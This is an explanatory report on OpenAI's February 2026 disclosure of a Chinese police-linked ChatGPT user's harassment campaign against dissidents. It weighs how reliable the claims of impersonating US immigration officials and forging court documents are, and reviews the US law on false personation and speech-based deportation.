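# Impersonating US immigration officials and forging US court documents to silence Chinese dissidents

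## What OpenAI reported in February 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI described a covert campaign against critics of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It had learned of the campaign from a ChatGPT user whom it calls an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to the user, Chinese operators once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, who apparently lived in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. The user also quoted a Chinese security official as saying that operators had forged US county court documents and submitted them to a social media platform to get a post removed or an account suspended. The official said that the operators had not completed the attempt, but that it showed potential.

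OpenAI is the only source for either episode, and nobody else has confirmed them. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI's 35-page report, covers the two episodes in three sentences in the body. It gives no dates and does not name the dissident, the operators or the security official. It also does not say whether the supposed immigration officials came to the door, telephoned or appeared on a screen. The word "disguised" suggests that the dissident saw them, but it is one word in a paraphrase. For the court documents, the report omits the county, the kind of document, the platform and the platform's response. Lyngaas's CNN article, *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, says the forgers were targeting a dissident's account, which is likely but goes a little further than OpenAI's wording.

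### One account and its paperwork

OpenAI released its findings on 25 February 2026. The page that introduces them, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), places them in a two-year series on the abuse of the company's models. The campaign against dissidents is the last of seven case studies. The others include a fake dating agency run from Cambodia and a content farm with links to Russia.

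The case study rests on a single account, which OpenAI banned. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* makes this clear, although its headline refers to a group. Some reporters called the user an "official", but OpenAI describes the user's connection to law enforcement more vaguely. The company does not give the user's agency, rank or place of work, or explain how it made that connection.

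The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports, which are internal accounts of work done. These seem closer to office paperwork than to the diary Lyngaas compares them to, since they came at regular intervals (at least one was monthly) and covered the work of whole teams. OpenAI acknowledges that it can neither prove nor disprove everything in them.

The user asked for more than editing once, in mid-October 2025, when they wanted help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi. She was about to become prime minister of Japan and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* adds that the operators probably used Chinese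 models on their own machines instead.

The Chinese government rejected the report the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, told reporters that she was not familiar with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Savov's Bloomberg article *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, also describes covert operations from China, but these involved two other clusters of accounts and aimed to manipulate American arguments about AI and technology policy.

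### The police, the campaign and Spamouflage

OpenAI's case study refers to "Chinese law enforcement" and sometimes to "public security", the ordinary Chinese term for the police. It does not name the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which oversees China's national police, but the natural reading is that the user worked for or alongside the MPS or one of its local branches. In 2023, US federal prosecutors charged 34 MPS officers over the harassment of dissidents abroad.

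The user called the campaign "cyber special operations," which OpenAI describes as covert influence operations against adversaries at home and abroad. The campaign was less like propaganda, and less confined to the internet, than that description suggests. The user repeatedly stressed the value of combining online and offline work. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters, and circulated the photographs as if the posters were genuine. In another, the user described the arrest and interrogation in China of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

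When the critics live abroad, this is transnational repression, a government's attempts to intimidate, silence or harm critics outside its borders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Transnational Repression (TNR)* defines it broadly to include any tactics that foreign governments use across borders to "harm, intimidate, threaten, harass, or coerce individuals". The UN human rights office also requires that the act aim to deter, silence or punish dissent, criticism or human rights advocacy, and its definition covers acts by a state's proxies as well as by the state itself. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* (2026), which compares the definitions, notes some debate over whether the victim must have a national tie to the government responsible. If such a tie is required, the plan against Takaichi would be only foreign interference, while the pursuit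 of Chinese dissidents is transnational repression under any of these definitions.

Freedom House, an American organisation that has helped popularise the term since 2021, counted 1,375 physical incidents by 54 governments between 2014 and 2025. China was responsible for the most, with 319, followed by Turkey with 160. The count covers acts such as assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations, but leaves out online intimidation and threats from a distance because they are hard to quantify. It would therefore include very little of what the user described.

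The American episodes can be compared with one of Freedom House's categories, in which a government co-opts another country's institutions, for instance by abusing the Interpol system so that a host state detains the person it wants. This requires a real police force or court to act on bad information. The operators in the user's account had no American agency or court to act for them, and they impersonated immigration officials and forged court documents.

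Spamouflage, from "spam" and "camouflage", is researchers' name for a long-running network of fake pro-Beijing accounts. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) first described it in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, a report for the investigations firm Graphika. They found that hijacked and fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook were boosting attacks on the Hong Kong protesters, to little effect. More clusters of similar accounts turned up in the following years. Michigan Public (2023) reported that researchers suspected the clusters were connected but could not prove it.

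In August 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, linked them as parts of one operation. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) announced the removal of 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages and traced the operation across more than 50 platforms and forums. The people running it worked from different parts of China, sometimes hundreds of miles apart, but shared the same internet infrastructure and posted the same material. Each cluster kept something like office hours, with activity rising in mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, stopping for lunch and supper, and picking up again in the evening. Hundreds of accounts made identical "personal" comments, sometimes with a serial number still attached, as though copied from a numbered list. The operation drew very little attention from real people.

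Rosen (2023), Meta's chief information security officer, wrote in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that the company could now link Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta did not explain what the links were.

A website links the ChatGPT user's activity to this network. In one prompt, the user claimed that the teams had published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a site that they described as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those words form the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in May 2024, and the phrase is odd enough to make coincidence unlikely. This connects one piece of the user's campaign to Spamouflage but does not show that the campaign and Spamouflage are the same thing. Ben Nimmo co-wrote the Graphika study, led the work at Meta and is now OpenAI's principal investigator,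 so the three companies' findings are less independent than they may look.

### The size of the campaign, according to the user

According to Axios, Nimmo told reporters that the operations were "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". The numbers behind that judgement come from the user, and OpenAI was more cautious when it summarised them in its own words.

| | The user's claim | OpenAI's summary |
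|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 operators in the user's province, with equivalent teams in other provinces | At least hundreds |
| Accounts | Thousands, many of them fake or under the operation's direction | Thousands of fake accounts |
| Foreign platforms | Over 300 | Scores of platforms |
| Tactics | Over 100 | Dozens |

Nobody outside the system knows how many provinces have such a team or how large the others are, so there is no good basis for multiplying the 300 operators by the thirty-odd provinces and regions of mainland China to get a national total of about 9,000. OpenAI does not do so. The 300 worked on Chinese platforms as well as foreign ones, so they did not spend all their time on critics abroad. The user put their output at millions of posts on Chinese platforms and tens of thousands on foreign ones.

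The figure for platforms is also hard to interpret. Meta's investigators found Spamouflage on a little over 50 sites. The user may have been counting every small forum where anyone had opened an account, or exaggerating, or describing something bigger than Meta could see. The hundred tactics, listed under headings such as manipulating narratives and exploiting platforms, ranged from trolling a dissident's posts to hacking livestreams and putting pressure on families. Such a detailed list reflects a taste for cataloguing as much as capability, but the work of compiling it fits a standing bureaucracy better than a few freelancers.

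### The targets

Li Ying, usually called Teacher Li, is the best known of the people the user named. He was an art student in Italy when protests against China's Covid lockdowns broke out in November 2022. BBC's *A cartoon cat has been vexing China’s censors* describes how he relayed footage and news of arrests from inside the country through his X account, Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher, which had a cartoon cat as its picture. In March 2026, the advocacy group ChinaAid reported in *Italy Deports Eight Chinese Citizens* that Italy had issued deportation orders against eight Chinese citizens it accused of harassing and threatening him. No public evidence connects those eight people to the ChatGPT user.

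Safeguard Defenders is a human rights organisation founded in late 2016 that supports local activists in Asia. In May 2024 it published an investigation into the attacks on Li, according to China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium*. By then the group had long been a target itself. Nimmo and colleagues had found a Spamouflage cartoon that attacked it as "Protection guard", evidently a machine translation of its name.

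Hui Bo is a critic whose verified X account had about 11,000 followers in late November 2025. OpenAI says little else about him. The operators falsely announced the death of Jie Lijian, a dissident. The user's reports also mention Wang Dan, a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and a pro-Taiwan account on X. OpenAI does not say whether any of these people is the dissident whom the fake immigration officials warned.

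### Four kinds of borrowed authority

Of the hundred or so tactics, four show most clearly how the campaign targeted individuals. The first is false personation, the legal term for pretending to be an official and acting in that role, as the operators did when they posed as immigration officers. The second is forging court documents to persuade a platform to remove content. The third is mass reporting, which means filing many coordinated complaints against one account so that the platform will punish it whether or not it broke a rule. The user claimed to have filed thousands against Hui's replies. The fourth is falsifying a person's public identity, either with a fake death notice, as in Jie's case, or with lookalike accounts that copy the person's name and picture, so that anyone searching for Hui finds an impostor.

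All these tactics rely on the authority or credibility of someone other than the Chinese government. A fake warning from an immigration officer frightens people because the real agency can detain and deport them, and platforms take a forged court document seriously because they take real courts seriously. Mass reporting uses a platform's rules against the people they are supposed to protect. A false obituary works because few readers suspect that anyone would invent one.

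Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, drew a similar distinction in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, an OpenAI newsletter released with the report. She wrote that this was "the weaponization of platform governance" rather than persuasion in the traditional sense. The phrase fits the court documents and the mass reporting very well, but it fits the immigration episode less well, since no platform is known to have been involved.

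Spamouflage's posts failed because they needed an audience and almost never found one. That failure is less reassuring about forged court documents and false immigration officers, because a forged document can work if the employee who handles it believes it, and a false officer can work if the dissident does. The death notice did need an audience, since a rumour spreads only if people pass it on, and it also left the plainest public traces of these tactics.

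## How far the records can be trusted

OpenAI has not published the status reports, only an English summary that includes a few of the user's own phrases. Readers have to judge separately whether the user wrote what OpenAI attributes to them, whether the events took place, and who ordered them. The user could have reported in good faith an operation that a colleague made up. Even if an operation was real, a city police bureau or a contractor who wanted more work could have started it without the central government's knowledge.

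Authorship is the easiest of these questions to settle. OpenAI could read the prompts, so authorship would be in doubt only if the company had invented or badly misread them. Invention seems very unlikely, because OpenAI has published such case studies for two years and gave handles, dates and screenshots that outsiders can check. Misreading is a smaller worry, but it matters more than usual here because the two episodes take up only three sentences and the reader depends on the translation of a single verb. The user may not have written every line, since they wanted help polishing drafts and a report on several teams' work probably drew on what other people had told its author.

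### Who told whom

OpenAI's public account of the immigration episode is based on what a user told ChatGPT. OpenAI does not explain how the user knew about it. The user may have taken part, read a colleague's account or heard the story at a meeting, so it may have passed through an unknown number of other people first.

The court story passed through an extra teller. A security official described the forgery, the user quoted the official, and OpenAI paraphrased the user. Each extra teller normally makes a story less reliable, but the official's admission that the operators had not finished the work makes this one more believable. Someone trying to impress would more likely have claimed that the account was suspended. The admission is weak evidence, though, because the official also thought the attempt showed potential and may have wanted to try again. The immigration story includes no such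 admission, and OpenAI does not say whether the dissident believed the warning or stopped speaking out.

### What investigators found

OpenAI's investigators searched the open internet for traces of what the user had described. A claim counts as matched if public traces fit it, partly matched if they fit part of it, and unmatched if nobody has found any. OpenAI does not use these grades, but its findings fit them fairly easily.

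| The user's claim | Grade | Public traces |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtag campaign against Takaichi | Matched | The hashtag, on several platforms from late October 2025 |
| Requests to Japanese influencers for support | Unmatched | None reported |
| Website exposing more than 20 dissidents | Matched | A site with the same odd name |
| Harassment of Teacher Li and Safeguard Defenders | Matched | Hostile replies from an X account that later used the hashtag |
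| False claims tying three dissidents to a sex scandal | Matched | Posts naming the same three people, from about mid-2023 |
| False death of Jie Lijian | Matched | Rumours and an obituary from August 2023 |
| Lookalike accounts | Matched | Copies of Hui Bo and others on X and Bluesky |
| Mass reporting of Hui Bo | Partly matched | A restricted account, but no sight of the complaints |
| Harassment of a pro-Taiwan account by over 50 fake ones | Unmatched | None reported |
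| Hostile posters near relatives' homes | Unmatched | None reported |
| Posing as US immigration officials | Unmatched | None reported |
| Forging US county court documents | Unmatched | None reported |

The grades record what a search found, not whether each claim is true. Claims about hashtags are easy to support if true, because hashtags are public. A conversation between a dissident and someone posing as an immigration officer leaves nothing for a search engine to find, and platforms do not usually publish the legal papers they receive. The lack of public reports about the immigration episode is some evidence against it, since a dissident who saw through the impersonation might well have spoken up. But a dissident who believed the officers were real would not have known there was a Chinese operation to report.

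OpenAI also chose which examples to publish. The user mentioned over 100 tactics, but OpenAI presents only a handful that it found evidence of. It does not list all the tactics or say how many it looked for without success.

Several of the hits also concern old events. Voice of America covered the rumours about Jie in 2023, and the website exposing dissidents had been public knowledge since 2024. A boastful official could have read about either and claimed credit. The campaign against Takaichi is a much better test, because OpenAI received the plan before the posts appeared.

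### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

The plan that the user brought to ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 had six parts:

- Post hostile comments about Takaichi and amplify them.
- Attack her position on immigration, partly by emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from accounts that posed as foreign residents.
- Use fake accounts and local internet users to build up pressure over the cost of living.
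- Accuse her of far-right leanings.
- Stir up anger about US tariffs, to distract from relations with China.
- Spread favourable comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

The status report that the user brought back after ChatGPT's refusal had five headings, much like those in the draft but without Inner Mongolia. In it, the user claimed that the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags, one of which OpenAI translates as "right-wing symbiont".

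The refusal seems to have covered only the planning. OpenAI's summary states that the user "used ChatGPT to edit" their status reports and mentions no refusal of those requests, so the model may have declined to help plan the campaign and then edited reports about it.

The hashtag was real but very rare. OpenAI found it on X, on Blogspot (a blogging service) and on Pixiv (a Japanese site for artists), in posts starting in late October. It accompanied memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the harm that US tariffs were doing to Japanese farmers. One meme pasted her into a photograph with a representative of Issuikai, a Japanese nationalist group. The dates of the accounts also fit, since most of those OpenAI identified were from around late October. One Pixiv user made all their posts on 27 October, and a YouTube channel with the same material opened that day.

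The YouTube channel's owner also posted one video of Takaichi three times, first under an English title on 27 October, then with the hashtag on 6 November, and then with a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese on 18 November. OpenAI infers that the same operators had updated their slogan. That seems right, and the change suggests that whoever wrote the first version was not fluent in Japanese.

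This match is hard to explain away. The plan came before the campaign, so the user cannot simply have noticed the campaign and claimed it afterwards. The hashtag's tiny audience is some of the best evidence that the user had inside knowledge, because an outsider would have been very unlikely to come across it. As of 28 November, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views.

The match still has gaps. The posts that OpenAI describes mainly concern the far-right and tariff themes. Nobody has found the influencers, and OpenAI does not report that anyone received the fake emails. The posts also do not show who ran the accounts, but one X account offers a lead. It posted five tweets with the original hashtag on 19 November. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January 2025 to a tweet in which Teacher Li quoted a Safeguard Defenders study. The replies included insults and accusations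 of spying. The same account had attacked a foreign politician and two of the user's other named targets, as one would expect if the same teams handled both jobs. However, this is only one account, and it could have changed hands.

### What one match says about another claim

The Takaichi episode all but rules out the possibility that the user simply invented operations to fill a monthly report. It doesn't rule out an official who reported real work accurately when a superior could check it and embellished when nobody could, since that official would also have got the hashtag right. A superior can look up a hashtag in a minute, but would find it much harder to learn whether somebody had posed as an American officer to a dissident overseas.

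The match should raise confidence a good deal in the user's other claims about posts and accounts, especially those about their own province. It should raise confidence much less in claims about an offline encounter abroad, and even less in something a security official told them. The match cannot show that every story the user passed on was accurate, but it does make it less likely that they invented the two American episodes outright, because it shows that they had access to real operations and sometimes described them correctly.

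The status reports may be embellished, because people whose standing depends on such documents have a reason to present an idea as a practice or a single attempt as a capability. Earlier Chinese operations also documented their own work. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a network of Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write propaganda and to draft a performance review, which set out the steps taken to establish and run the operation. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes such reviews as written for the operators' bosses, and mentions a second Chinese operation that produced marketing materials about its work.

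But the user also recorded some failures. By the user's count, platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within the first few days, and another update gave unflattering figures on reach. These admissions make the reports more believable, since someone writing only to impress would have left them out. But most of them concern things a superior could have discovered anyway, and an official can also use a setback to argue for more staff. The admissions are therefore better evidence that the user was describing real work than that the user never exaggerated it.

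### OpenAI's own interests

OpenAI benefits from its own account of the case, in which ChatGPT refused the worst request, the campaign apparently went ahead without it, and the user's teams relied largely on models from Chinese competitors. In OpenAI's newsletter, Baker moved from the case to an argument about policy, writing that the advantage in AI will go partly to "whoever sets the defaults". By June 2026, on the page introducing its report on American tech debates, the company was presenting its threat reports as part of a mission to build "democratic AI". That report also covered false claims about ChatGPT, so OpenAI was now writing about operations in which it was a target.

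None of this shows that OpenAI distorted the evidence. It published some facts that a company trying to raise the alarm might have left out, such as the tiny audiences for the Takaichi posts and its admission that it could not verify everything. It may also have good reasons to withhold the prompts, which could expose dissidents or its detection methods. But without them, readers cannot check the translation, see what the user wrote just before or after the two American episodes, or judge whether OpenAI picked the most striking lines from much dull material.

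The body of OpenAI's report describes one occasion on which operators posed as immigration officials and one unfinished attempt to use forged court documents. But the opening summary lists "forging documents and impersonating US officials" among the campaign's tactics, which makes them sound like regular practice. Baker's newsletter mentions the court documents but not that the attempt was unfinished.

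### Who gave the orders

OpenAI's description of the user is vague enough to cover a police officer, a civilian clerk or an outside contractor. In the "Sneer Review" case, one user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI noted that it had no independent evidence for this. OpenAI gave no such warning about the user's link to the police in the February case. This suggests that it had better evidence, but it has not shown that evidence.

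The content of the reports suggests police involvement. The user wrote about an arrest and interrogation, the movements of plain-clothes officers and the number of operators in their own province, all of which a police employee would be well placed to know. The link to Spamouflage is further evidence, though it relies on an attribution that Meta did not explain.

The 2023 charges against 34 MPS officers offer firmer support because they came from US prosecutors rather than a technology company. Prosecutors accused the officers of using fake accounts to harass critics, hacking into livestreams, trying to recruit sympathetic influencers and publishing a dissident's private details. They also alleged that officers had recruited a security engineer from at least one Western communications company. The user described several of the same methods. The charges are unproven, and the user could have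 read them, but they show that American investigators had independently reached a similar picture of Chinese police work more than two years earlier. However, the parallels OpenAI draws from them do not include impersonating American officials or forging court papers.

OpenAI concludes that Chinese law enforcement as a whole "is implementing a strategy" of cyber special operations, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one person's files. The user's references to equivalent teams in other provinces could reflect central direction, but they could also reflect provincial forces copying one another or competing for approval. OpenAI has published nothing that identifies an order from the MPS or anyone above it. In the court episode, even the branch of government is uncertain, since a "Chinese security official" might belong to the police or to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian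 intelligence agency. The police were probably involved in the campaign, but it is not known who approved either of the American episodes, if anyone did.

### Beijing's denials and outside opinion

After the denial that Savov reported on 26 February, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning went further on 27 February and rejected the allegations as completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). Neither news report mentions her addressing the hashtag, the immigration officials or the court documents. Both exchanges are missing from the ministry's English transcripts, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* and the transcript for the following day. The denials are weak evidence, because the ministry would very probably have issued them whether or not the story was true.

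There has been little outside comment on the report, and none of it verifies the contents. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lyngaas that the report "clearly demonstrates" how China uses AI in information operations, but this judgement about what the report means takes its contents as given. Members of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party announced that they were reviewing the findings, according to NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* (2026).

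An unsigned *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written in support of Teacher Li, says the report confirms what overseas dissidents have experienced for years. Their experience is independent evidence of the harassment, but not of who ordered it or of the two American episodes. The statement also attributes to the 300 operators in one province all the accounts and platforms that the user claimed for the operations as a whole.

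### Where press coverage goes too far

Many news reports gave the user a more official role than OpenAI did. Lyngaas and Jiji Press called the user a law enforcement official, and The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Says China Tried to Use ChatGPT to Smear Japanese Prime Minister* placed the official in China's "judicial authorities", which OpenAI never mentions. CyberScoop wrote in a subheading that a law enforcement agency, rather than one user, had uploaded the reports.

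Other accounts overstate ChatGPT's role. Jiji Press wrote that the user had asked ChatGPT to post and spread negative comments, but the user had asked for help with a plan that involved posting them. SC Media's *OpenAI: ChatGPT weaponized in Chinese influence campaign* describes the police using ChatGPT to "deploy" operations and generate status reports, though OpenAI says the user mostly wanted existing reports edited. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026) lists the impersonation of US officials among "AI-enabled actions", but OpenAI reports no use of AI in that episode.

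HEAL Security's *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks* is wrong from the headline onwards. OpenAI did not confirm the user's claim that operators had hacked livestreams, and it found no sign that ChatGPT had played a part. Axios made a subtler change, reporting that OpenAI thought the Takaichi campaign had probably used Chinese models. In its written report, OpenAI links such models to the wider effort and says of the Takaichi campaign only that it seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. Nimmo may have gone further when he briefed reporters.

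Errors about the court documents matter most because so little is known about them. NTD wrote that the user had described creating the documents, but the user was quoting an official about other people's work. NTD also attributed a sentence about "productivity and scale" to the report that is not in it. Lyngaas did call the forgery an effort, but left out the official's admission that the operators had not completed it. Taiwan News did report that the operators never fully carried out the attempt.

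## Posing as US immigration officials

By the user's unconfirmed account, operators posing as US immigration officials warned a dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. OpenAI does not report that they mentioned deportation, asked for money or tried to detain anyone. But their choice of agency implied a threat of deportation, since operators who only wanted to accuse someone of a crime could have posed as ordinary police. If the episode happened as the user described, it was probably a federal crime.

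### What the law forbids

The crime is false personation, under section 912 of Title 18 of the US Code. The law, as reproduced in Justia's *Officer or employee of the United States* (2020), covers anyone who "falsely assumes or pretends to be an officer or employee" of the federal government and then either "acts as such" or uses the pretence to demand or obtain "any money, paper, document, or thing of value". The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine or both.

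| Element | The reported episode |
|---|---|
| Pretending to be a federal officer | Present, if the user's account is true |
| Acting as an officer | Probably present, in the warning itself |
| Or demanding or obtaining something of value | Not reported |

The pretence is the easier element to prove. The U.S. Department of Justice's *False Personation*, an archived guide for prosecutors, cites cases in which courts accepted a spoken claim or a counterfeit badge as proof. Conduct alone can be enough. In *Heskett v. United States* (1932), a federal appeals court found that the defendants had pretended to be immigration officers by asking about passports. The impersonated officer must be federal, so section 912 does not cover someone who poses as a county deputy or a Chinese policeman.

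A bare warning less obviously counts as acting as an officer. A man who boasts in a bar that he works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, has pretended to be an officer without doing anything an officer does. The operators went further by applying the law to a particular person and telling that person the result. A defence lawyer could reply that anyone may give a warning, and that the operators issued no order and used no official power.

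That defence looks weak in light of *United States v. Lepowitch* (1943), which concerned men accused of posing as FBI agents to learn where someone was. Section 912's predecessor required an intent to defraud, and the Supreme Court held that trying to deceive a person into doing something they would not otherwise have done was enough. Congress dropped the fraud wording five years later. A false warning meant to stop someone from speaking closely fits the Court's description.

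The dissident probably did not have to believe the warning for it to be a crime. Some courts have required proof that the victim relied on the pretence, but the U.S. Department of Justice rejects this view in its guide and traces it to a misreading of an older Supreme Court case. Section 912 also protects the reputation of the federal service, which an impostor can damage without fooling anyone.

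GovInfo's *False Personation* (2021) lists a separate section next to section 912 for impostors who make arrests or searches. That section would apply if the operators had detained or searched the dissident. Prosecutors rarely use section 912. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, counted 21 prosecutions and 16 convictions under it in fiscal year 2026 up to June.

### If the caller is abroad

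OpenAI does not say where the operators were. If they were in the United States, their location would not hinder a prosecution. If they called or appeared on video from China, a defendant could point out that section 912 does not mention conduct abroad, and that American courts normally presume federal laws apply only within US territory.

Prosecutors would have two good answers. First, the dissident apparently heard the warning in the United States, so part of the offence took place there. Second, since *United States v. Bowman* (1922), courts have been more willing to apply a criminal law abroad when the crime targets the US government itself, as misusing its officers' authority arguably does.

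Prosecutors have used false personation charges against callers overseas. In 2016 they charged dozens of people over a fraud run from call centres in India, whose staff posed as US tax and immigration officials and threatened people with arrest or deportation unless they paid. One organiser, Hitesh Patel, was extradited from Singapore, pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to impersonate federal officers, and was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2020. Because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested the territorial argument, but his case shows that an impostor working from abroad can be extradited if he travels. An operator who stays in China is much safer, since China and the United States have no extradition treaty.

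### Why the threat could work

For the warning to silence a dissident, the dissident would have to take three claims seriously:

1. US immigration authorities can take away my right to stay.
2. These people may really be immigration officers.
3. The authorities might punish me for what I said.

A dissident who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the officers are real may still stop posting, because real officers could detain them or force them to return to China.

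OpenAI does not give this dissident's immigration status, which determines how far their right to stay in the US depends on the authorities. A US citizen has little to fear from an immigration officer who knows the law, but a student on a visa, an asylum seeker or even a permanent resident has more to lose. About 15 per cent of asylum applications from Chinese nationals decided in 2024 were rejected, according to Michigan Public. That rate is fairly low, but applicants with pending cases cannot know whether theirs will be rejected.

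An immigration officer also has less power than the threat implies. An officer can arrest someone and start a deportation case, but an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, usually decides whether that person must leave the country. Someone who knows this might be less afraid of deportation but might still fear the weeks or months of detention that can come before a hearing.

Dissidents have difficulty checking whether an immigration officer is real, partly because many real officers wore masks and plain clothes during the enforcement campaign of 2025. Federal regulations require officers to identify themselves when they make an arrest, but only as soon as it is practical and safe. The best way to expose a false officer is to ask the real agency, but the dissident has just been told to fear that agency. Someone with a weak immigration case may reasonably prefer not to draw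 its attention.

The claim that someone could be punished for speech is the hardest of the three to judge. It would have sounded far-fetched to many lawyers in 2023, but much less so in 2025. The user's story has no date, so it is unclear whether the operators were exploiting the events of 2025 or had the idea earlier.

### Speech and deportation in US law

Noncitizens in the United States have free speech rights, but the law is less settled on how well those rights protect them from deportation. The most cited precedent is *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945). The government had spent years trying to deport Harry Bridges, an Australian who led the dockworkers' union on the Pacific coast, for alleged affiliation with the Communist Party. The Supreme Court overturned the deportation order, and the majority wrote that foreigners living in the country have freedom of speech and of the press. But the Court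 decided the case on narrower grounds: officials had read "affiliation" too broadly and had relied on improper evidence.

Two later decisions help the government. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Court allowed the deportation of long-term residents for past membership in the Communist Party, rejecting their free speech argument. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), it held that people who are in the country unlawfully generally cannot fight deportation by arguing that the government singled them out for their views. A dissident with a flaw in their immigration record therefore has less protection than the language of *Bridges* suggests.

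The government also has a law that applies directly to some speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has relied on a provision allowing the deportation of noncitizens whose presence has "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. The provision protects lawful statements and beliefs unless the secretary personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake, which an ordinary immigration officer cannot do. That determination does not mean that anyone has committed a crime, so a warning that someone's statements "had broken the law" would misdescribe even this provision.

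In March 2025 the administration began using these powers against foreign students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism. It tried to deport Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead the protests at Columbia University. Masked officers in plain clothes arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, on the street after the State Department revoked her visa. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. Her arrest made it easier to believe that an immigration officer might visit someone over something they had written, and might not be in uniform.

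### The professors' lawsuit

On the day of Öztürk's arrest, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued to stop the deportations. After a two-week trial, Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting pro-Palestinian protesters to chill their speech, in violation of the First Amendment. *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, the case page of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which brought the suit on their behalf, describes academics who had withdrawn from conferences and stayed away from protests. Some people fell silent without ever being arrested, which is the effect that someone posing as an immigration official would want.

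Young's order of 22 January 2026 declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. It also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge any adverse change in their immigration status, but an appeals court has suspended that part. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* describes the order as protecting the associations' noncitizen members from punishment for pro-Palestinian advocacy. Even before the suspension, the order would have done much less for a Chinese dissident who belonged to neither association.

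One issue in the appeal is whether Young's court could hear the case. The plaintiffs argue in ACLU of Maine's *AAUP Response Brief to Appeal* (2026) that two provisions limiting lawsuits over deportation do not block their case, and that noncitizens' right to political speech "holds even in the context of deportation". The government filed its answer on 29 October, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026). By late November both sides had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date.

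In August 2026, while the appeal was pending, a second judge reached a similar result. US District Judge Noël Wise ruled that policies of deporting foreign students for their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

The law therefore seems to protect outspoken noncitizens better than the news of early 2025 suggested, though higher courts could still change that. Court victories usually come after the arrest, so they are less comforting to someone deciding whether to post. But all this enforcement was directed at criticism of Israel. Critics of the Chinese Communist Party are in a different political position, and when Rubio announced in May 2025 that the United States would revoke Chinese students' visas, he singled out those with connections to the party. A well-informed dissident would have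 had reason to wonder why American officials were defending Beijing.

### Guan Heng

The case of Guan Heng, a Chinese dissident whom US officers actually detained, is a better guide to what someone like the user's target might fear. In 2020 Guan secretly filmed detention facilities in Xinjiang, where China has held large numbers of Uyghurs and other minorities. Michigan Public reported that he left China in July 2021, before publishing the footage, flew to Ecuador and then the Bahamas, and crossed to the United States in a small inflatable boat. He then applied for asylum.

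Immigration officers detained Guan in an enforcement operation in August 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, said the reason was his illegal entry and did not mention his filming. Guan recalls in Human Rights in China's *Man who filmed Uyghur concentration camps now fights for his own freedom* that the officers "only care about how I entered the country". His pending asylum claim, valid work permit and New York driving licence made no difference to them.

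DHS at first planned to deport Guan to Uganda. It dropped the plan in December after his case attracted public concern and attention in Congress, according to AP. On 28 January 2026, immigration judge Charles Ouslander granted him asylum. NextShark's *Chinese whistleblower granted asylum after exposing Xinjiang abuses* reports that the judge found his testimony "credible and worthy of belief" and noted that Chinese authorities had questioned his family after the video came out. Guan was due for release the following week, after more than five months in custody.

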